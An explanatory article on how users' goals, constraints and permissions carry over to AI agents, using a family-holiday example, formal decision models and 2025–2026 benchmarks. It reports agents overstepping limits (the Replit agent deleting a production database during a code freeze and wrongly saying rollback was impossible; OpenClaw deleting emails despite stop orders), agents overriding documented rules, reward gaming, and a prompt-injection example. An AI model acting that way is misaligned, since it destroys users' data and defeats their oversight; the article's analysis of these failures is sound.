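# Delegated intent in AI agents: how a person's goals, limits and permissions are carried out by software

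## What a person hands over to an AI agent

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions to complete a task for someone. A language model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, and running it in a loop. The model picks an action, the surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. According to *Interagency AI Agent Guidance*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of advice that cybersecurity agencies in five countries published in May 2026, each agent also has its own memory, permissions and outside data sources. Much of what agents do is ordinary office work, such as filling in forms, editing files and pressing buttons.

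The user is the person who gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. Lawyers and economists would call this person the "principal", and they use "agent" for a party who acts for a principal. An AI agent is a program, and whether the legal term applies to it is a separate question.

Agents differ from ordinary tools in who chooses the steps. Someone who books a flight on an airline's website chooses the dates, flight and seat, and makes the payment. With fixed automation, the designer chooses the steps beforehand, as in a script that checks one fare every night and sends an alert when it drops. An agent chooses steps that neither the user nor the designer has settled. *Building effective agents* (December 2024), an engineering guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow code paths laid down by a programmer,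 and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns of higher costs and compounding errors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, because those solutions may carry less risk.

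The border between automation and delegation is not sharp. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a device with a setpoint, such as a thermostat, as working under a minimal, partial mandate, because a person has given it a condition to maintain and can change or clear that condition at will. The device is a delegated system but not a delegated agent, because it has almost no discretion.

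People let an agent choose the steps of a task because they often cannot specify them. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to spell out every action on the way. Some decisions on the road also leave no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has these capacities to a low degree. An agent that someone asks for a cinema ticket has them to a higher degree, since it may look up showings, read reviews, weigh the person's known tastes and pay without further prompting. For now, Chai and Railton write, people mostly still supply the end goal, and the software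 is free to choose the sub-goals and the plan. Delegation in this sense means giving another party a task together with some authority and discretion over how to do it.

### A family holiday for 5,000 dollars

Suppose a user with a partner and two children tells an agent, "Book us a week by the sea in July for at most 5,000 dollars." The agent can read the user's email and calendar, search travel sites and charge a credit card.

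That sentence and the settings around it have five parts. The goal is the outcome the user wants, a family holiday by the sea. The constraints limit how the agent may reach it. The user stated the month and the price, but took for granted that four people need four beds and that the agent should not lie about the children's ages to get a cheaper fare. Context is the information the agent uses to interpret the request, so the same sentence from another family would call for a different booking. Here, the context might include a work trip in the calendar for the second week of July, or an old email complaining about a hotel without a lift.

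Permissions are grants that a computer system enforces, and they are easy to confuse with constraints. The 5,000 dollars in the request is a constraint, and an agent that misreads it can still spend 9,000. If the user sets a 5,000 dollar limit on the card through the bank, the bank's system will decline the larger charge however the agent reads the request. Autonomy, the remaining part, is how much the agent may decide and do before it must ask or report. The request leaves this unclear, because "book" seems to let the agent pay without asking, but many people who say it would expect to see the hotel first.

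These parts vary independently. A user can give an agent wide permissions and very little autonomy, or a strict budget and no useful context. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, likewise treats constraints, the need for context and the degree of autonomy as separate features of a delegated task. It adds reversibility, which affects how much freedom it is wise to give the agent. A user can delete a draft email to a hotel but can't undo a non-refundable payment. The paper recommends tighter control over irreversible actions.

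### From intent to outcome

The user's intent is what the user wants to bring about, including what they leave unsaid. The user expresses this intent in an instruction, the agent interprets the instruction and acts on it, and the action leads to an outcome. Something can go wrong at any of these steps.

Delegation can fail before the agent does anything, because the request may leave out something the user wants. For example, a user who wants a beach where a four-year-old can paddle safely might write only "by the sea". Sometimes the user has not yet decided what they want, so no request could specify it.

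The agent then has to decide what the words mean, such as whether the 5,000 dollars cover meals and whether a hotel ten minutes' drive from the beach is "by the sea". According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, any gap between what the user meant and the version the agent works from carries over into the agent's later behaviour. The user cannot observe the agent's internal state, so they may not discover an early misreading until the confirmation email arrives.

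An agent may also act outside its instructions. In October 2026 researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of cases over thousands of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The fault can be hard to locate, as in a well-known case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait, but it began deleting them. The most likely explanation is that the instruction dropped out of the model's working memory as the system compressed a very large inbox. If so, the agent had already lost Yue's instruction when it began deleting emails.

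Outsiders can interfere with the same link. A hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling visiting agents to book the most expensive suite, an attack called prompt injection. An agent that complied would be using valid credentials, so a record that it acted on behalf of a user does not prove that the user intended the action. *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, from the security vendor Arcjet, makes this point about the vendor's own field.

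A reasonable action can end badly even when nobody misunderstood anything. The ferry crew might go on strike, or the hotel might close its pool the week the family arrives. The outcome is harder to trace when the agent passes parts of the job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that anyone could reasonably expect a user to audit a program several handoffs away, such as the one that chose the airport transfer.

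### What delegation transfers

Tomašev and colleagues treat splitting a task into pieces and handing them out as only part of delegation. They define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and ways for the parties to establish trust. This definition describes delegation done well, so the holiday request, with its loose wording and no agreed checks, falls short of it but is still delegation.

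The definition also groups authority with responsibility, though the two may not transfer together. A user can easily give an agent the authority to pay by connecting a card. Responsibility is harder to transfer, because the agent owns nothing with which to refund the family, and it is unclear what anyone would achieve by blaming it. Tomašev and his co-authors warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of agents. They propose fixed points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. The first option presumably requires a person or company behind the agent who can pay.

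Contract law defines delegation more narrowly, as the transfer of a duty from a delegator to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee, the party entitled to the performance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies this structure to AI agents. It suits an employee whose manager wanted the trip booked. It suits the family less well, because the user owes the holiday to nobody a court would recognise. In the paper's own example, an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox while it operates inside the company network. This involves a grant of authority but no obvious duty. The two accounts have authority in common.

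### Whether anyone can delegate an intent

Security writers use "delegated intent" to mean the purpose a person has authorized an agent to serve, recorded in a form a machine can check. NHIMG's *Delegated Intent*, an industry glossary entry, ties the term to a particular person, purpose and resource. In one of its examples, an employee lets an agent write a reply in a single customer-support thread, with read-only access to the case record and five minutes to finish. NHIMG warns against mistaking a broad, standing credential for delegated intent, and acknowledges that vendors disagree on what kind of object should record it.

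*Bounded Agents* (2026) works out the logic. Whoever opens a session declares the task in advance, along with the resources and actions that belong to it and any resources that are off limits. Ordinary access control settles whether the agent may do a thing. The declared intent settles whether the thing is relevant to the task. On the holiday job, an agent with full access to the user's email could open last year's hotel booking but could not start unsubscribing from newsletters. The check can only narrow what the agent may do. If everything in the declaration $\Psi$ lies within the scope $S$ that the agent already has, then for any action $a$

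$$\mathrm{Admit}_{\Psi}(a) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Admit}_{S}(a),$$

so whatever passes the intent check also passes the scope check, while the reverse does not hold.

In a company, a security system may rely on intent that does not come from the user. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's trusted intent comes from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. The system does not treat the user's request as trusted, and evaluates it against that intent.

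In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) argue that obligations can pass from one party to another but intents cannot. They define an intent as an internal state made up of a goal, a plan and a readiness to commit to the plan. A party that takes on an obligation may then form its own intent. In their example of a system that matches patients to clinical trials, the software's intent is to find the best trials for a patient, and the physician's is to see that enrolment is safe and appropriate. When staffing changes, a hospital can move the duty to decide on enrolment to another physician, but that physician has to supply their own concern for the patient.

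Milosevic and Rabhi also express the claim as a formula, which is weaker than their prose. Under the formula, no two agents have identical intents. But two people can have distinct intents with the same content, as when both parents want a week by the sea, and the formula doesn't rule out that one parent got the idea from the other.

"Intent" can mean either the wanting or the thing wanted, and this distinction mostly settles the dispute. After sending the request, the user still wants the holiday as before. The argument does not depend on whether the software wants anything, since a program with no states of mind could not have taken over the user's. The security writers use "intent" to mean the thing wanted, which people can write down, copy and check actions against. The risk in their usage is that people can mistake a tidy record for the whole wish. For example, a declaration that reads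 "family holiday, July, 5,000 dollars" does not mention that the family includes a four-year-old.

From here on, "intent" means what the user wants to bring about, and it stays with the user. "Delegated intent" means that same intent when the user has asked an agent to carry it out. A "mandate" is a stored, checkable record of what the user authorized, and it is often digitally signed.

### Operational authority, authorship and responsibility

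The agent does receive operational authority, the power to act in the world on the user's behalf. When it pays the hotel, the money leaves the user's account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such a grant exactly for online accounts. The user can revoke it, and remains the party to the contract while the agent acts as a representative. The agent may do only what the user was already entitled to do and has authorized, and the grant concerns only how the user exercises an existing right. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on Hobbes and Locke, likewise treats the delegate as the principal's means of using an entitlement the principal already has. An agent that used its access to collect training data for the company behind its model would therefore breach its relationship with the user, even if it arranged the holiday well. These are arguments about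 how platforms and the law ought to treat agents, and a travel company may disagree with them.

Operational authority is fairly easy to trace. The credentials described in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* would let the travel site check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what that user has permitted. Authorship is harder to establish. A person is the author of an act when it expresses that person's decision, and philosophers disagree about what this requires. The user decided on a holiday by the sea, but the agent selected the hotel, and the user may first learn its name from the confirmation.

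People tend to remain responsible for what an agent does, in the sense that others may fairly ask them to answer for the outcome. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, stresses in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that humans are ultimately accountable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations there need not follow the framework but are still legally accountable for what their agents do. Milosevic and Rabhi let software take on obligations but leave legal responsibility with legal entities.

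Under a rule of this kind, someone must answer for the result whether or not they had any real say in it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a human lacks meaningful control over the result and is there mainly to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the agent books a non-refundable week at the wrong resort, the user did grant the authority it used, but never saw the choice it made. How far that choice was the user's own, and how much of the blame and cost the user should bear, depends on more than the permissions.

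## Goals: what the user said and what the user meant

An agent asked for a family week by the sea could aim at several different things, which lead to different hotels. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six: the user's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. The paper is about AI in general, but this part mostly considers one person directing one system.

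### Five ways to book the same holiday

Taken literally, the instruction requires only a week in July, a place by the sea and a price of at most 5,000 dollars. A double room beside a container port for 1,900 dollars meets those requirements, even during the user's work trip. Gabriel illustrates this kind of failure with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and was granted exactly that. More recently, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners failed in the same way, circling endlessly to collect points and never finishing the race.

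An agent that aims at the user's intention books four beds, avoids the dates of the work trip and looks for a beach where a four-year-old can paddle. To do this, it needs to know a lot about what people usually mean, most of which nobody writes down. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instruction and intention, but points out that an intention can be misinformed or harmful, so an agent that understands it perfectly may still do damage.

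Suppose the user's email shows bookings at the same crowded resort three summers in a row. An agent guided by revealed preferences would book it a fourth time. But the family may have gone there because they love it or because it was all they could afford before a pay rise, and the bookings fit both explanations. Gabriel makes the general point that many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour. People also adapt their preferences to the options they have had. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although developers rely on them heavily.

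The user has not read the resort's website, which lists building work and a closed pool in July. If they knew this, they would prefer the quieter hotel in the next bay, so an agent guided by informed preferences books that one. The agent has to guess how the missing fact would change the user's mind. Gabriel adds that a well-informed person can still want something harmful. In the holiday case, the agent can easily avoid guessing by telling the user about the building work and letting them choose.

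Finally, the inbox contains three overdue credit card notices. An agent that serves the user's objective interests might book four nights at a campsite for 900 dollars and leave the rest for the debt. Gabriel sees much to recommend in this aim, because such an agent would not help people harm themselves. But he objects that people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest, and gives stealing as an example. A user who asked for a week in a hotel would probably object that the agent hadn't booked what they asked for.

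Gabriel's sixth option, moral values, includes concern for other people and the natural world, and might count against flying. He favours principles that combine the options and let the person direct the agent within moral limits. For someone delegating a holiday, intention is the natural target. The further an agent moves from intention towards interests, the more it has to know about the user's life, and the harder it is for the user to say that the agent got the job wrong.

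### Why instructions are incomplete

Writing better instructions helps only up to a point, for reasons lawyers and economists have long known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would settle what each side must do in every possible situation, but real contracts don't, even when they look complete. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither side means the seller to be bound by the promise if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

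Some gaps in a user's instructions arise because nobody can foresee every situation. Others are deliberate, because thinking through an unlikely case and writing an instruction for it takes more effort than it is worth. Some terms are hard to state or verify. If a user asks for a "relaxing" hotel, for example, no one could settle a dispute over whether the hotel was relaxing. A user may also sensibly leave a matter open until more information arrives, such as by waiting to see prices before choosing between a hotel and a flat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misstated goals in AI are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models.

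Human contracts work even when they leave things out, because law and custom supply implied terms. For example, a court will read a term about hurricanes into a contract for peas that doesn't mention them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can fill gaps in this way.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the user's first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have worked out 52 per cent from the project itself, and would presumably have needed the user for the rest.

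### A stated goal as evidence

If instructions are always incomplete, an agent can treat them as evidence about what the user wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) expresses this idea mathematically for robots that follow a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the robot can pick the highest-scoring course. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to drive on dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function that covers dirt, grass and the target, but she doesn't think of lava. The function gives no sensible score for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

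The key assumption is that people state goals that would work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols, let $w^*$ be the true goal, $\tilde{w}$ the stated goal and $\tilde{M}$ the situation the person was imagining. Then

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde{w},\tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of action, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as price or time spent on grass, and $\pi$ describes what the agent would do if it pursued the stated goal. The expression in square brackets is therefore the value of the resulting behaviour, as measured by the true goal. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the person is at choosing what to state. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true goal:

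$$P(w^*\mid\tilde{w},\tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M})\,P(w^*).$$

A small example shows why the imagined situation matters. The user writes "the cheapest hotel by the sea". Before reading this, the agent assigns equal probability to two possible goals: only price matters, or price matters but the water must also be safe for the children. The agent finds a cheap hotel on a beach with strong currents and a more expensive one in a calm bay. The cheap hotel is worth 3 if only price matters and 0 if safety matters too. The hotel in the calm bay is worth 2 in either case.

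Suppose first that the user was thinking of the resorts they know, all of which have calm water. Adding "with calm water" to the request would have ruled out none of them, so a user with either goal was equally likely to leave it out. The omission therefore leaves the probability of each goal at 50 per cent. The cheap hotel has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, compared with 2 for the hotel on the calm bay, so the agent should book the calm bay.

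If the user had looked at both hotels before writing, the agent could learn more from the same words. With $\beta=1$, and a choice between writing "cheapest" and "cheapest with calm water", a user who cares only about price writes "cheapest" with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2)\approx0.73$. A user who cares about safety writes it with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^2)\approx0.12$. The probability that the user cares only about price rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 86 per cent. The cheap hotel's expected value is now about 2.6, so the agent should book it.

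Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan more cautiously than this. It chose the course of action with the best worst-case result across the plausible goals. With the hotels, that rule picks the calm bay in both cases. In simulated grid worlds, it kept the robot away from lava far more reliably than literal planning did, even when the robot had no sensor category for lava. But the same caution steers a robot away from good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if the true goal is not among the candidates, and the simulations used very simple goals. The researchers expected that asking the person follow-up questions would be a better use of the robot's uncertainty.

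### When to ask

Asking has a cost too, since an agent that checks every detail saves its user little work. Suppose an agent has a best guess about what the user meant, with probability $p$ that the guess is wrong. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a wrong guess and $k$ the cost of interrupting. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$p\,C > k.$$

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a hotel ten minutes' drive from the beach is not what the user meant by "by the sea". If a wrong guess would waste 1,500 dollars on a non-refundable booking, the expected loss is 300 dollars. If the user would pay five dollars to avoid an interruption, the agent should ask, and asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 5/1,500, or one in 300. With free cancellation, the user might pay only ten dollars to avoid the bother of a wrong guess. The expected loss is then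 two dollars, so the agent should book and mention it afterwards.

Things are a little different when the agent is considering something the user never requested, such as a hire car, because it can also do nothing. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this case in 1999 for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. If $G$ is the user's having the goal and $E$ the evidence, the expected utility of acting is

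$$eu(A\mid E)=p(G\mid E)\,u(A,G)+[1-p(G\mid E)]\,u(A,\neg G).$$

The program calculates the value of asking and of doing nothing in a similar way, then takes the best of the three options. Suppose booking the car is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants the car and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants a car is below 25 per cent, ask if it is between 25 and 80 per cent, and book if it is above 80 per cent. Horvitz noted that these thresholds should change with circumstances. For instance, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else.

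Both calculations depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. If an agent wrongly puts the chance of misreading "by the sea" at one in 1,000, it calculates an expected loss of only 1.50 dollars on the non-refundable room and books without asking. There is also some evidence that agents give too little weight to $C$. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 69 kinds of task in running software systems, varying how clear the request was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong one, while cues about possible damage had only a weak effect.

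### What agents do with incomplete tasks

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested whether agents notice when they need to ask for clarification. They took 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. One query asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing detail only if the question was about that detail.

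On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of the gaps by asking, while GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered only 14 per cent. The models solved 86 to 91 per cent of these tasks within three attempts when they had all the information at the start. When they had to decide whether to ask, Opus solved 39 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5 per cent. On the software repairs, no model uncovered more than 37 per cent of the gaps or solved more than 9 per cent of the tasks. Only about a quarter of the questions Opus asked on the software tasks concerned a real gap.

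These falls are steep because, by design, one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus read the database tasks but not open the databases, the share of gaps it uncovered fell from 61 to 11 per cent. That finding probably applies to the newer models too. An agent often has to start the work before it can see what is missing, so asking questions at the outset will not catch everything.

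How much asking helps is clearer from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, who built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 dollars to the freelancer. The agent received an incomplete request, put as many questions as it liked to a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. For two models the researchers compared three conditions:

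| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are percentages of tasks that passed every test. Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between agents' scores without full information and their scores with it. Part of the remaining gap arose because agents misunderstood the answers. Across nine models, agents misstated 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra scored highest after asking, at 67 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60 per cent.

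Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify important details, so the results don't show how often agents ask unprompted. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested older models and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44 per cent of the cases where information was missing when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in 18 per cent when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the wording. Llama 3.1, once encouraged, asked about nearly everything, whether or not the request was complete.

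The benefit of asking the user also depends on how much a model can find out on its own. On one set of software tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points from being able to ask, while Sonnet 4.5, which had done best without asking, gained nothing.

Agents do ask users questions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's products. The Decoder reported from the study that the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. These counts cannot include questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

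### Literal obedience or inference

One possible response to some of these difficulties is an agent that simply does as it is told. Its user can predict what it will do, and anyone can compare the result with the request afterwards. In explaining the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it uses them for a few high-stakes matters. It otherwise prefers broad principles, because both people and models can apply rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated.

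Literal obedience also provides less certainty than it seems to. Hundreds of hotels satisfy "by the sea in July for at most 5,000 dollars", and the wording gives no reason to choose one over another. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) suggests that an instruction grants a licence instead of defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. By that test, most everyday requests are licences. Checking the result against the wording gives the family very little protection, because the container port hotel would pass.

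The case for inference is that it gets closer to what people need. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 64 software and research tasks in which the simulated user understood only part of the problem. In one task, customers' payments keep timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries them. The project's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the module would charge people twice. Agents told to treat the user's request as evidence, and to investigate before building, met more of the true requirements than agents told to treat it as complete. For the eight strongest models, the advantage on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points.

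Agents that inferred what the user wanted still missed a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 3 per cent of the tasks when it followed the request literally, 11 per cent when it inferred, and 64 per cent when it received the complete requirements. The failures also support the main objection to inference, that an agent may infer the wrong thing and confidently act on it. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs and found that in a quarter of them, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and then defended it through later rounds. A user would find that harder to foresee than a literal mistake. Inference also has no obvious stopping point. An agent that reads about a work trip in the user's inbox can also read about their credit card debt there, and if it concludes that they should stay at a campsite, it is no longer carrying out their plan.

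Inference therefore seems the better default for filling gaps, provided that it does not override what the user said and that the user can see the result before it becomes hard to change. Huang describes software tools that already ask the user to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. For the holiday, the agent might write: "First week of July, four beds, shallow sandy beach, 4,600 dollars with breakfast, no refund." The user can correct that in a few seconds and later check the booking against it.

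The benefit has to come from the user's correction, because a plan by itself adds little. When Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan before starting work, none solved more tasks, and two met a smaller share of the requirements than without a plan. The models often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. A user who doesn't know about the currents will approve a summary that omits them.

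## Constraints: limits the agent is told and limits it must infer

A goal ranks outcomes, so an agent pursuing it can tell a better holiday from a worse one. A constraint rules out some ways of reaching the goal and leaves the rest unranked. If $V(x)$ is the value to the user of a course of action $x$, and $A$ is the set of actions that the constraints leave open, the agent should choose

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in A}V(x).$$

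Suppose a 5,400-dollar hotel scores 9 for a family and a 4,800-dollar hotel scores 7. Under a firm limit of 5,000 dollars, the agent books the second. A developer might instead deduct 0.1 from a hotel's score for every 100 dollars over budget. The agent would then book the more expensive hotel, because 9 − 0.4 is still more than 7. If the limit is firm and every suitable hotel exceeds it, the agent should tell the user so instead of booking the one that exceeds it least.

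*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical test for telling a "side constraint" from the goal: removing a side constraint leaves the task the same but makes different behaviour acceptable. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email Sarah that they will be late, and to show them a draft before sending anything from now on. The goal is for Sarah to know that the user will be late. The side constraint is the rule about drafts, which also covers later emails until the user withdraws it. By this test, "by the sea" is part of the goal, because without it the user would be asking for a different holiday.

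### Stated limits, unstated limits and conditions for asking

Some constraints are stated in the request, such as "spend no more than 5,000 dollars". The agent may still have to interpret them, but it at least has words to work from.

Users state some limits but leave many more unstated because any competent helper would assume them. Someone booking a holiday doesn't add "do not delete my other bookings" or "do not cancel the dentist to free up the dates". The agent has to infer these limits from what the task needs and what the user would plainly object to. Booking a hotel never requires deleting a flight booking, so an agent about to delete one has good reason to stop. Other cases are less clear, such as joining a hotel's loyalty scheme to get a discount.

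A third kind of constraint requires the agent to ask before taking certain actions, as in "nothing non-refundable without checking". The agent may search, compare and even fill in the payment form, but it must wait for the user's agreement before it pays. Users can also leave these constraints unstated, and people disagree about when they apply.

### Limits in words and limits in software

A limit a user writes in a prompt works only if the model can still read it and gives it enough weight. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and the user's first message may drop out of that window during a long task. Even if the message is still there, the model may choose an action that serves the goal but breaks the limit.

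A limit in the surrounding software, such as the spending limit on the user's card, depends on neither. But software can enforce only what a developer can turn into a check, and no payment system can determine whether a beach is safe for a four-year-old. Users therefore have to express many limits, including some very important ones, only in words.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a service that creates software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, but the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

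The freeze was only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. SaaStr's team had assumed that the app's test version had its own database, but it shared one with the live version, and the agent could write to it. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. According to Fortune (2025), it later wrote that it had panicked and had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. That statement is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

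Lemkin also said he had given the agent an instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account connects these warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark straight after describing a database of 4,000 people the agent had invented. Either way, repeating the instruction did not make the agent comply. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke his latest freeze seconds later.

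Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes an early version of the separation, which gave developers a test database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the production database opens read-only in the company's database tool. An agent confined to the test database can ignore a freeze without damaging customers' records. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, presumably because the user must leave that mode for the agent to do any work.

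### The inbox that was too big

The best-known case of an agent that lost an instruction to ask before acting involves Summer Yue's inbox. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots. The agent ran commands to bin every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

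Yue had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. She attributed the failure on her much larger real inbox to compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary so the model can keep working. But she was not sure this explained everything. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

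Yue's stop messages were also limits in words, and they had no more effect than the first instruction. Ending the program was a limit that didn't depend on the model following instructions. The agent later apologised and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. That may help if the software loads the memory into every session, but the rule still works only if the model follows it.

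Wang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation by staging a similar inbox clean-up 100 times with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act. After the history passed 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue".

| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
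|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the limit restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the limit (37 per cent) and 2 of the 25 with it (8 per cent). This difference makes Yue's explanation credible, though it can't show what happened on her machine. The 13 sessions in the last row also show that the model can still disobey a limit after it is put back in view.

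### What summaries leave out

Compaction removes some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find 269 user constraints, including requirements for the product itself, in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, and to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 19 per cent of the constraints overall, but only 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone.

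Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include what the user has forbidden. An agent can also recover many product requirements by rereading the files it has already written. For example, a half-built booking page shows that the user wanted a booking page, but not that the user wanted the payment code left alone.

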